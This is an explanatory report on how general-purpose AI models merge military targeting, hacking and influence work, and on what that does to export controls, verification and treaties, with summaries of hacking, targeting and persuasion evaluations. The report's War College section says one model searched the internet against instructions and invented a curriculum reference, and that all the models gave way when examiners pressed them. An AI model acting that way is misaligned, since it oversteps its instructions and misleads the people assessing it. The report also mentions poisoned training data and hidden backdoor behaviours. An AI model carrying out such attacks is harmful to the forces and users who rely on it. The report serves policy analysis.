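# One AI model for military, cyber and influence work, and what it does to export controls, verification and treaties

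## How the three kinds of program were separate, and the rules that assumed it

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and describing pictures. Everyday chatbots run on such models. Armed forces, hackers and propagandists also use them to help choose military targets, break into computers and run influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to shape what a population believes or does. Until recently, each of these three kinds of work needed its own software, data and staff. Governments wrote their export controls, inspection schemes and treaties when that was the case, and now have to apply them to one model with many uses. How well that can work depends on how separate the programs were, and on which parts of the separation the rules relied on.

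### General-purpose models and specialised systems

A specialised system is software that does one task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They start from the task and express it as training data, a large set of inputs each labelled with the correct answer. Training adjusts the system until it reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new inputs. For example, a system that finds vehicles in drone video learns from frames on which people have marked the vehicles. It can do nothing else, and for a new task the developers usually start from scratch.

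Developers of a general-purpose model start without a particular task in mind. To build a language model, they hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision, because the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it by hand. To fill in missing words well in arbitrary text, the model has to build some internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for many tasks it wasn't trained to do. The European Union's AI Act accordingly defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The terms "foundation model" and "generative AI" often mean much the same thing.

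Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can do, and has little to do with how capable it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats "frontier" models, those at or near the best of their time, as a subset of general-purpose ones. A 2025 California statute draws the same distinction, defining a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A small, dated model that can summarise a report, write a little code and translate a letter is still general-purpose.

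Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the developers can see how customers use the model, refuse some requests and close accounts. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer seeing what they use it for. Misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) by the think tank IISD.

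A user can fit a general-purpose model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Wang and colleagues point out that the user doesn't need to know how the original model was made, and that its developers don't need to know about the fine-tuning. A user can also leave the weights unchanged and write a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, data and instructions. In the Pentagon's current targeting software, the harness is a layer made by the data company Palantir that gives a language model access to military documents and tools, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. With a different harness, the same weights could serve a hospital or a law firm.

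### Project Maven

That targeting software grew out of a much narrower project. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. His memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts were counting cars and people by eye and typing the counts into spreadsheets, and most of the footage went unwatched.

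The team's work cost about $70 million, according to Gregory Allen's account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Allen, 2017). People labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million within weeks. Allen wrote that it needed that many because a detector has to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. The Defense Department had spent years and billions of dollars moving its computing to the cloud, but none of the new systems suited training neural networks, so the team built its own computing clusters from scratch. It fielded its first algorithms in early December, just over six months after the project started.

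The resulting system looked for 38 classes of object. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told a conference that the algorithm was about 75 lines of code inside a "larger software-hardware container". So the older systems had something like a harness too. The difference is that in 2017 the algorithm had to learn its one job from data gathered for that job. Cukor's team hired a labelling company, bought graphics processors and ran a competition among vendors for the algorithms.

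Some of this carried over. Allen expected other projects to reuse the computing clusters, and the satellite-imagery analysts were already building their own version of Maven. But he wrote that every successor would need a plan for getting and labelling its own large training set. The labelling also continued. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Ben Van Roo, a former Maven contractor who now runs a defence AI company, puts the later training data at four million or more labelled military objects.

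### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest between 2013 and 2016 to find out whether machines could hack without human help. More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. The organisers had to build the environment the machines competed in. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes a purpose-built network with no outside connection, and DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) adds that the software on it was custom-written, full of planted bugs, and new to everyone. *Communications of the ACM* reported that the operating system, DECREE, was also new. Each machine had to find flaws in the software, use them to attack the other machines, and repair its own copies.

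*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), by David Brumley, describes the work behind Mayhem, the system with which his company ForAllSecure won the challenge. His group at Carnegie Mellon University had been doing the underlying research for over a decade. Mayhem needed a tool to translate compiled programs into a form that software can analyse, and it then used two methods to find bugs. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead down each path through the code. Fuzzing feeds the program large amounts of malformed input and watches for crashes. Fuzzing made 67 percent of the final finds, though often only after symbolic execution had reached a promising stretch of code. The team then wrote more software to repair programs without their source code, and another component to decide when a repair was worth applying,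 since a patch that slowed a program by more than 5 percent could lose points.

Mayhem could find bugs in a wide range of programs. In an earlier study, the group ran it over 37,391 programs and found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. But it could look only for the classes of flaw that its makers had programmed into it, whereas human hackers, as Brumley points out, invent new classes. Mayhem later played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and finished last of fifteen, not far behind the team above it. Brumley sells this technology and had reason to present it well, which makes his account of its limits more believable.

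DARPA described the exercise as defensive, but the scoring rewarded working attacks. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so defensive and offensive hacking software already differed little before general-purpose models arrived.

### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented influence operation of the same years used hardly any special software. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The U.S. Department of Justice charged the company in February 2018. The indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, consists of allegations, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, supports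 its main points and adds accounts from former employees.

According to the indictment, the company employed hundreds of people, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine ranking, computing and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty of them worked in the group aimed at the United States. That group was part of a larger project that also addressed Russians and people in other countries, and by September 2016 the project's budget was over $1.25 million a month. Staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays so that posts would fit the calendar. In June 2014, two employees toured at least nine US states to gather material.

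Former employees' accounts show that the company's money went mainly on people who could write fresh, plausible text in someone else's voice, hour after hour. One employee described a quota per shift of five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Managers fined people who copied old posts. Ordinary staff earned about 45,000 roubles a month, while those on the English-language desk could earn up to 65,000. Advertising cost much less, about $100,000 over two years.

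### Four separations

These programs differed from one another in four ways, which do not have to stand or fall together.

The clearest separation was technical. Maven's detector could not find a software bug, Mayhem could not recognise a truck, and neither could write a comment under a news story. In the present Maven system, an image detector and a language model work side by side, but Van Roo points out that they differ in architecture, training data and how they fail. Targeting work was itself split across several systems. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in 2026 that staff had earlier moved information by hand among "about eight or nine systems".

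The programs were organisationally separate, meaning that different people did the work under different authorities. Maven answered to the under secretary of defense for intelligence. The hacking contest belonged to a research agency and drew on universities and security firms. The Russian operation was nominally a private company. The separation was never complete, most clearly in Russia. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, spread hacked material and also ran its own influence work on social media. Prigozhin had links to the Wagner Group, a private army. One state, and sometimes one man, was therefore involved in several kinds of program. Still, different people with different skills did the daily work, so a state that wanted all three kinds of program had to recruit separately for each.

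Different laws applied to the three kinds of program. Prosecutors pursued the Internet Research Agency for evading the ban on foreign election spending and the duty of foreign agents to register, for lying on visa applications, and for bank fraud and identity theft. None of those offences depends on what software the defendants used. Breaking into someone else's computer is ordinarily a crime under different statutes. The law of war governs Maven. Allen noted that little is at stake when software counts cars, but that the same footage can help decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked.

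The observable separation is whether outsiders can tell the programs apart. Arms control scholars use a similar term, distinguishability, for how easily an observer can tell the military version or use of a technology from the civilian one. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to watch, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The three programs vary by this measure. Drones are visible, and so were the several hundred people working shifts at 55 Savushkina Street, which journalists were describing by 2014 and 2015. The posts were much harder to recognise, and the Senate committee had to rely largely on the social media companies to identify them. A bug-finding program leaves almost nothing to see from outside. Observers could mostly tell apart buildings, equipment and payrolls,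 and only rarely the code. This looks like the weakest of the four separations, and it was weak before any general-purpose model existed.

### The rules that relied on them

Three kinds of international rule depend on these differences. Control lists identify goods and software by their technical features and require a licence to export them, so they work best where an official can infer an item's purpose from its features. Verification, which means checking whether parties comply with an agreement, has worked best with things that inspectors or satellites can recognise and count, such as missile launchers. Treaties mostly deal with a single weapon or type of operation, on the assumption that everyone can identify it.

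Civilian regulation of AI has already met the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers spent a decade designing tools for specialised systems and then began applying them to general-purpose ones. A New Mexico bill, for instance, would require disclosure of who owns the data sets behind a system and which factors in the data it uses. Cukor's team could have disclosed this for its labelled images, but the developers of a model trained on a large part of the public internet could hardly begin to. Testing is difficult for a similar reason. An examiner can measure how often a detector misses a truck, because the task is fixed and the right answers are known, but a model without a fixed task has no single score of that kind. Wang and colleagues conclude that because such a model's uses have so little in common, a regulator who wants to control the model itself has few features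 to work with beyond its size and the computing power used to train it, and these are often poor guides to the harm that a particular use might do.

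## Why one model can do the work of many programs, in theory

The argument that general-purpose models weaken the separation between military, cyber and influence programs has three premises. The first is that broad training gives a model skills that hacking, targeting and persuasion all use, such as reading code, matching records, planning, and writing for a particular audience. The second is that adapting a finished model to a new task takes far fewer resources than building a new system. The third is that an observer who sees the model cannot tell which task it serves. If all three hold, a government no longer needs a separate technical effort for each kind of work, and its rivals lose one way of telling the programs apart.

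### Skills that several programs share

Suppose a town museum inherits four boxes of papers from a shipping company and can afford to conserve only a tenth of them. The curator photographs everything and asks a general-purpose model to rank the items by their value to an exhibition on emigration. The boxes hold letters in two languages, invoices, a crew list and a water-stained ledger. To rank them, the model has to read each format, work out that the "J. Olsen" on the crew list is probably the Johan Olsen who wrote one of the letters, judge each item's value to the exhibition, and give reasons the curator can check.

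The same steps work outside museums. They turn a list of software faults into a maintenance schedule that shows which to repair first. An intelligence analyst with a day's reports has a similar sorting task, as does a campaign office with ten thousand public comments. The skill of sorting is in the model's weights, and the harness supplies the documents and the purpose.

Companies have commercial reasons to build such skills, whatever anyone later does with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that specialised AI follows market demand, so a tool for a particular nuclear weapons problem is unlikely to be built if no industry wants it. Developers of general-purpose models, however, aim for strength in all mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning because that widens their market, and their models gain some competence relevant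 to weapons as a result. The same reasoning applies to military, cyber and influence programs. A company that hopes to sell one model to software firms, insurers and advertising agencies wants it to find bugs, cross-check records and write persuasive copy. Defence ministries therefore don't have to commission these skills, whereas Cukor's team had to pay for its labelled images.

Researchers disagree about how far the skills reach. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from, and that AI companies therefore fine-tune commercial models on military data. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, cites contrary evidence: GPT-4 could navigate a map and draw a picture in LaTeX, a typesetting language, though nobody had trained it to do either. Khlaaf and colleagues' claim looks too strong as stated, but a narrower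 version holds, because the public internet is full of code and persuasive prose and contains very little military radar data or classified imagery. The idea of shared skills is therefore better supported for hacking and influence work than for the parts of targeting that depend on sensors. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, also concedes that drones use different models from the ones behind office assistants, because they need spatial navigation and have to run on small onboard computers.

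### The cost of switching

Users can fine-tune an existing model for a new task instead of starting from scratch, as they would with a specialised system. Hickey adds that fine-tuning takes far less data than the original training, so converting a civilian model to military use can be cheap. Owners also have a financial reason to use one model for as many tasks as possible, because training a leading model is a large one-time cost and each later use costs comparatively little.

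However, a civilian model needs further work before a military can use it. Hickey lists research on the particular military application, fitting the model to hardware, testing it under military conditions, making it work with existing defence systems, and training staff in new routines. He measures how much civilian progress carries over with the ratio *y/x*, where *y* is the percentage improvement in military ability that results from an *x* percent improvement in civilian ability. A ratio near 1 means that civilian progress carries over almost fully, and a rival has little chance of telling civilian advances from military ones. Hickey judged the ratio low in July 2024, mainly because models were too unreliable for many military settings. He put no figure on it, and models have improved greatly since. But most of the work on his list falls to the organisation that adopts the model, and a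 better model removes only some of it.

Allison and Herzog report a similar doubt from the political scientist Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programs, as complexity, unwritten know-how and weak institutions held back earlier ones. They answer that commercial AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it well, and compare these people to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison works for skill with the tool but is less convincing for institutions, since a ministry whose staff use chatbots at home still has to buy, test and approve a system before relying on it.

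### Distinguishability and integration

The premise about the outside observer comes from an older debate about arms races. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the problem that the steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Jervis argued that this dilemma eases when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other and get some warning of an attack. A British army memo of 1903, which he quotes, shows how hard the distinction can be. Its author thought that a British railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, would bring a defensive advantage and a Russian railway there an offensive one.

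In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) shifted the focus from the distinction between offence and defence to the distinction between military and civilian use. They describe each technology by its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical characteristics, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, whether military and civilian versions are deployed in recognisably different ways, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It rises with the variety of uses and falls as the cost of each additional unit rises.

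The two variables create different problems for an agreement. Low distinguishability makes cheating easy to hide, so the parties need inspections or very good intelligence. High integration makes inspections dangerous, because an inspector who examines the technology also learns about its other uses. To check that a drone factory makes no armed drones, for example, an inspector would have to see how the country builds all its drones, including the commercial ones. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

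| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets since 1970) | States need inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Inspections would reveal too much, but states can mostly do without them (warships, aircraft) | States need inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970) |

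Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand case the "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods because their position changed, which made 29 cases. Rockets are an example of a technology that left the dead zone. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

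Space weapons became harder to identify as spacecraft became more versatile. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions because American officials were confident that they could recognise a weapon in orbit. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union turned to space stations and other craft that could make many kinds of rendezvous, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems. Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But it has few uses, and a country can admit inspectors to its reactors without revealing much about its army.

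The pattern is persuasive, but the data set is weaker in the dead zone, where only five of the 29 cases fall. One of them, biological technology, has a treaty, but one without verification. Another, motor vehicles, counts as strong support for the theory because no agreement exists, though the simpler explanation may be that no government wanted one. Most of the support there therefore has to come from cyber weapons, drones and satellites, and the article's detailed archival evidence concerns satellites.

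### Where general-purpose models fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think its military versions will probably look like the civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software. They also expect so many other technologies to depend on AI that states won't let outsiders inspect it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, rating civilian and military AI "inseparable". That rating is the author's own judgement, so it is a second opinion more than further evidence.

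Military and civilian uses of a general-purpose model are hard to tell apart on all four tests of distinguishability. The model's weights are a file, and a copy in a ministry is identical to a copy in a hospital. Development follows the same path for both uses until fine-tuning, and both may run in the same kind of data centre. Conversion can require only a new set of instructions, whereas moving a missile from a launch pad to a silo took years of construction. Hickey writes, "Whether a system is civilian or military depends on who the user is."

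He also shows that the difficulty varies from training to use. He rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software built around the model, and high for military hardware, since a missile launcher can be recognised whatever software it runs. One example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that uses narrow machine learning. By his account, Vladimir Putin could support its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles, so Moscow could tell that Washington had Iran in mind. Moscow could not draw that conclusion about a system that generalises to new kinds of missile, although Hickey accepts that the interceptors would also have to change. His remedies, based on a 1987 missile treaty, therefore put more weight on limiting weapons than on limiting models.

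This verdict has two limits. Vaynman and Volpe's data set covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It leaves out electricity, microprocessors, communications and manufacturing methods, which a general-purpose model resembles at least as much as it resembles a drone. Their classification of AI is therefore a forecast by analogy. Their theory also concerns the line between military and civilian use, whereas the lines between targeting, hacking and influence work fall partly within government. Even an observer who established that a model belonged to an intelligence service would not know which of the three it was doing.

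### Keeping military models apart from commercial ones

Khlaaf and colleagues, from the AI Now Institute, a research group, and the messaging service Signal, argue that it may be necessary to restore a separation by insulating military AI and personal data from commercial models. They are concerned about intelligence, surveillance and the finding of targets, which they think policymakers have neglected while worrying about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

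Their case begins with personal data. Commercial models learn from information about ordinary people that developers scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Through the model, data that helps a company aim an advertisement can also help an army identify a person for a target list. Khlaaf and colleagues find no reliable way to prevent this once the model is trained. Attackers can extract training data from a model's answers, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's data have in some cases exposed it. The other reasons concern the armed forces' own safety. An adversary can plant poisoned text on the web for developers to collect, or give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only later. Military engineers normally demand a record of where every component came from, and nobody can provide one for a model trained on much of the internet.

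Khlaaf and colleagues point out that their most serious examples, the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, are not general-purpose models. Those systems show what can go wrong when software uses personal data to help select targets. For general-purpose models, the 2024 paper relies mostly on proposals and sales pitches.

A government could respond by training a model for military use only. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to find out whether that is feasible without commercial sources, and warn that such a model would still make mistakes and leak its training data through its answers. It would address the privacy and security problems they raise and separate the government's model more clearly from everyone else's. But it would do little to separate military, cyber and influence work, because a military-only model with broad training could sort target reports, search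 code and draft propaganda as well as a commercial one. Foreign observers would see even less of it, since they would have no public version to test. Only a model that was good at one of these jobs and poor at the others would restore the technical separation, and the government would then lose the savings that made a general-purpose model attractive.

### Electricity, computers and networks

All three programs of the 2010s ran on electricity and computers, and the Internet Research Agency could not have existed without the internet, but nobody concluded that this made them one program. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and calls it an "enabler" rather than a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that nobody should discuss or regulate "AI" as such, even within the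 armed forces, because the word covers too many different systems. Vaynman and Volpe's reason for leaving out electricity supports this argument. They excluded technologies that states had little to gain from limiting, and most of these are indistinguishable and highly integrated, with no treaty limiting them. On this view, being indistinguishable is normal for useful technologies and no cause for concern.

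The comparison with electricity and computers is a good one, and it shows that the difference has to lie in the expert work each use requires. In an interview with The Wire China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives three marks of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, it has a wide variety of uses, and it has its full effect only when each sector develops other technologies to go with it. Electricity and computers gave all three programs a starting point, but Mayhem also needed bug-finding research, Maven needed labelled images, and the Internet Research Agency needed writers. This expert work had to be done separately for each program, which kept the three apart.

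A general-purpose model performs part of that expert work itself. The same weights can look for flaws in software and write comments under a news story. So a state that has acquired a model for one purpose already holds some of what it needs for the others. This was never true of a state that had acquired a power station. A model that replaces staff also removes some of the evidence, such as payrolls and crowded offices, that observers used to recognise the older programs.

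The difference is still one of degree. Word processors and spreadsheets took over clerical work in every ministry without changing what the ministries were for. Where a model summarises meetings or tidies a report, it is the same kind of tool, and the comparison with electricity holds. The comparison breaks down to the extent that the model does work for which a program once had to recruit its own specialists. If the older programs' costs are a guide, this should affect influence operations most, because they spent their money mainly on writing, and targeting least, because it also needs sensors, aircraft and labelled images. How much of this work current models can do has to be measured.

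States never wanted to restrain electricity, but they might want to restrain AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that AI is unusual because it spreads widely and could also be very destructive. By its account, railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, while nuclear technology is destructive but stays largely under government control. The claim about railways conflicts with the 1903 memo. Still, the contrast suggests that governments would need to see AI as potentially destructive before they cared about restraining it, because they have little reason to negotiate over a technology that only makes everyone more productive.

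### The same model in different programs

Two programs can share a model and have nothing else in common. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, treats dual use as the movement of algorithms, data sets, expertise, purchasing methods, standards and organisational routines between civilian, police and military settings. A system for mapping floods may later help to watch a border, for example. Each of these things can move without the others. When an army and a hacking unit license the same model, they use the same weights, but they do not share the army's drone footage, the hackers' stolen passwords or the legal authority under which each works.

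Programs can also merge without sharing a model. At the GRU, a chain of command joined hacking and influence work. A shared model may make such mergers more tempting, since a unit that gains the ability to write fluent English might try propaganda, but someone still has to order the merger.

Programs that share a model are still linked in some ways. A weakness in the weights affects every program that uses them, and Khlaaf and colleagues warn that attacks on one general-purpose model often work on others as well. If the model runs on its developer's servers, one company can see and refuse several kinds of use. Anyone who steals the weights gets a start on all of those uses at once. A rule that restricts the model itself affects every program that depends on it, as well as the hospital and the law firm that use it.

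## Tests of the same models on hacking, targeting and persuasion

If one set of weights can take over expert work in all three kinds of program, the same model should score well in tests of hacking, targeting and persuasion. No single test covers all three. Security specialists test hacking, political scientists test persuasion, and each group uses whatever models are current. Companies release new versions every few months, so the lists of tested models overlap only partly, and a comparison has to draw on scores from separate experiments.

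### Hacking

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. One of its methods is the cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model works alone while testers record how far it gets. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in.

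Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described it as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. It was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

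Open-weight models do worse, but anyone can download them. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running code from web pages. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. K3 never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

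AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. One attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two models got equally far.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no weakness planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its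 chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching, so the times and costs probably make it look more capable than it is.

Hacking involves several skills, which do not all improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent to Sol's 94 on simulated network attacks, 100 to 85 on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52 to 51 on evasion. The model went from no solutions to eleven out of eleven on Zero Energy but was hardly any better at evasion, and a test range without a security team would not have revealed that weakness. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

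### Targeting

A "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers the early steps of finding people and fixing their location, and some of the engineering for the strike. The company tested four of its own models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), along with Kimi K3 and, in some tests, GLM-5.2. It gave no scores for OpenAI or Google models.

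For the account-linking test, Anthropic generated messages and posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, spread over WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. In 200 tasks, a model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, and then sort the people into those an investigator would want to follow, their associates, and bystanders. The score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean of P, the share of the model's claimed links that are right, and R, the share of real links that it finds. A model that claims every possible link gets a high R but a very low P, and so a low F1.

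Mythos Preview did best on both parts. Kimi K3 kept up with the leaders on easy and medium linking tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented people took more care to hide. It matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting people. A median-length file held about 37,000 words. A person would need about 2.5 hours just to read it, while Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic admits that the generated posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the test is better for ranking the models than for predicting how they would do on real messages. The speed advantage over a human reader should still carry over.

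For the photograph test, Anthropic took 6,000 pictures from Flickr, removed the location data and asked the models where each one was taken, without tools or image search. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 47 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5, 384 km for Sonnet 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose because GeoGuessr players can turn and move around in Street View images, which are tied to roads, whereas the models got a single still picture of anything from a pub to a hillside.

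K3 and Sonnet 5 have the same median, but K3 placed 16.7 percent of the photographs within a kilometre and Sonnet 5 only 9.9 percent, a difference that matters to anyone looking for a person. Mythos Preview, the best model, placed 23.7 percent within a kilometre, so it was still more than a kilometre off on about three in four.

Anthropic then asked the models to find the home area of 1,697 Twitter users in a public data set from 2010, using one week of each user's posts. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that quoted a post. Median errors ranged from 20 km for Mythos Preview to 31 km for Sonnet 5, while always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km. To check whether the models had memorised the data set, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 other users, and no model did better than the New York guess.

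At least one model located the homes of 135 of the 1,697 users to within a kilometre. Most of these users had more or less given their address, for example by naming a university dormitory. Another 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local radio stations and sports teams. Anthropic attributes the remaining 23 correct guesses mostly to luck.

In the weapons tests, a model had to write code that steered a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle, dropped a load on a target, or flew a route while someone jammed or falsified the satellite navigation signal. After each test flight, the model received roughly the data a human engineer would get, such as the flight path and camera frames, and could change the code before the next flight. In the steering test, each model made 540 launches, with five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings. Anthropic counted every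 launch, including early ones with unfinished code, so a model had to find a working solution quickly to score well.

Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20 percent of its 540 launches, Mythos Preview on 13 percent, Mythos 5 on 10 percent, Kimi K3 on 1.6 percent and Sonnet 5 on 0.7 percent. Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured car on 80 percent of launches when it was parked and 47 percent when it moved at road speed. When the car's colour blended into the road, Opus 5 hit it on 8 percent of launches and the other models never hit it. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading car, or one parked among decoys.

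The best model varied by task. Mythos Preview led on accounts, photographs and text, and Opus 5 led on steering the drone. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were near perfect at dropping a load on a fixed target, while Mythos Preview was best against a camouflaged car that zigzagged among obstacles. Opus 5 was the only model to succeed with any regularity in gusty wind, on 28 percent of flights. Most models flew the route in the navigation test when the signal was clean. When the signal was cut, about a third of Opus 5's flights came within five metres of the destination. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, a long route with repeated false signals.

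*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how the college, which trains senior officers, gave its oral examination to four models in February and March 2026. Three panels of its teachers examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They asked two or three questions from the official list by voice and followed up as they would with an officer. The models had no course materials. All four passed. Claude averaged 3.98 on a scale that ends at 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

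The grades need some caution because all eight examiners knew they were grading software. The statistical test that sets Claude apart treats all 57 category grades as separate observations, although one examiner's three grades for the same performance are hardly independent. Claude's lead with all three panels is better evidence. ChatGPT searched the internet against instructions and invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and every model gave way when an examiner pressed it. The examination covers strategy and doctrine, such as how the United States should deter a rival in the Pacific, so a good grade doesn't show that a model can do targeting work such as finding a vehicle.

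### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a model or a human. The humans included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders beat the models' average.

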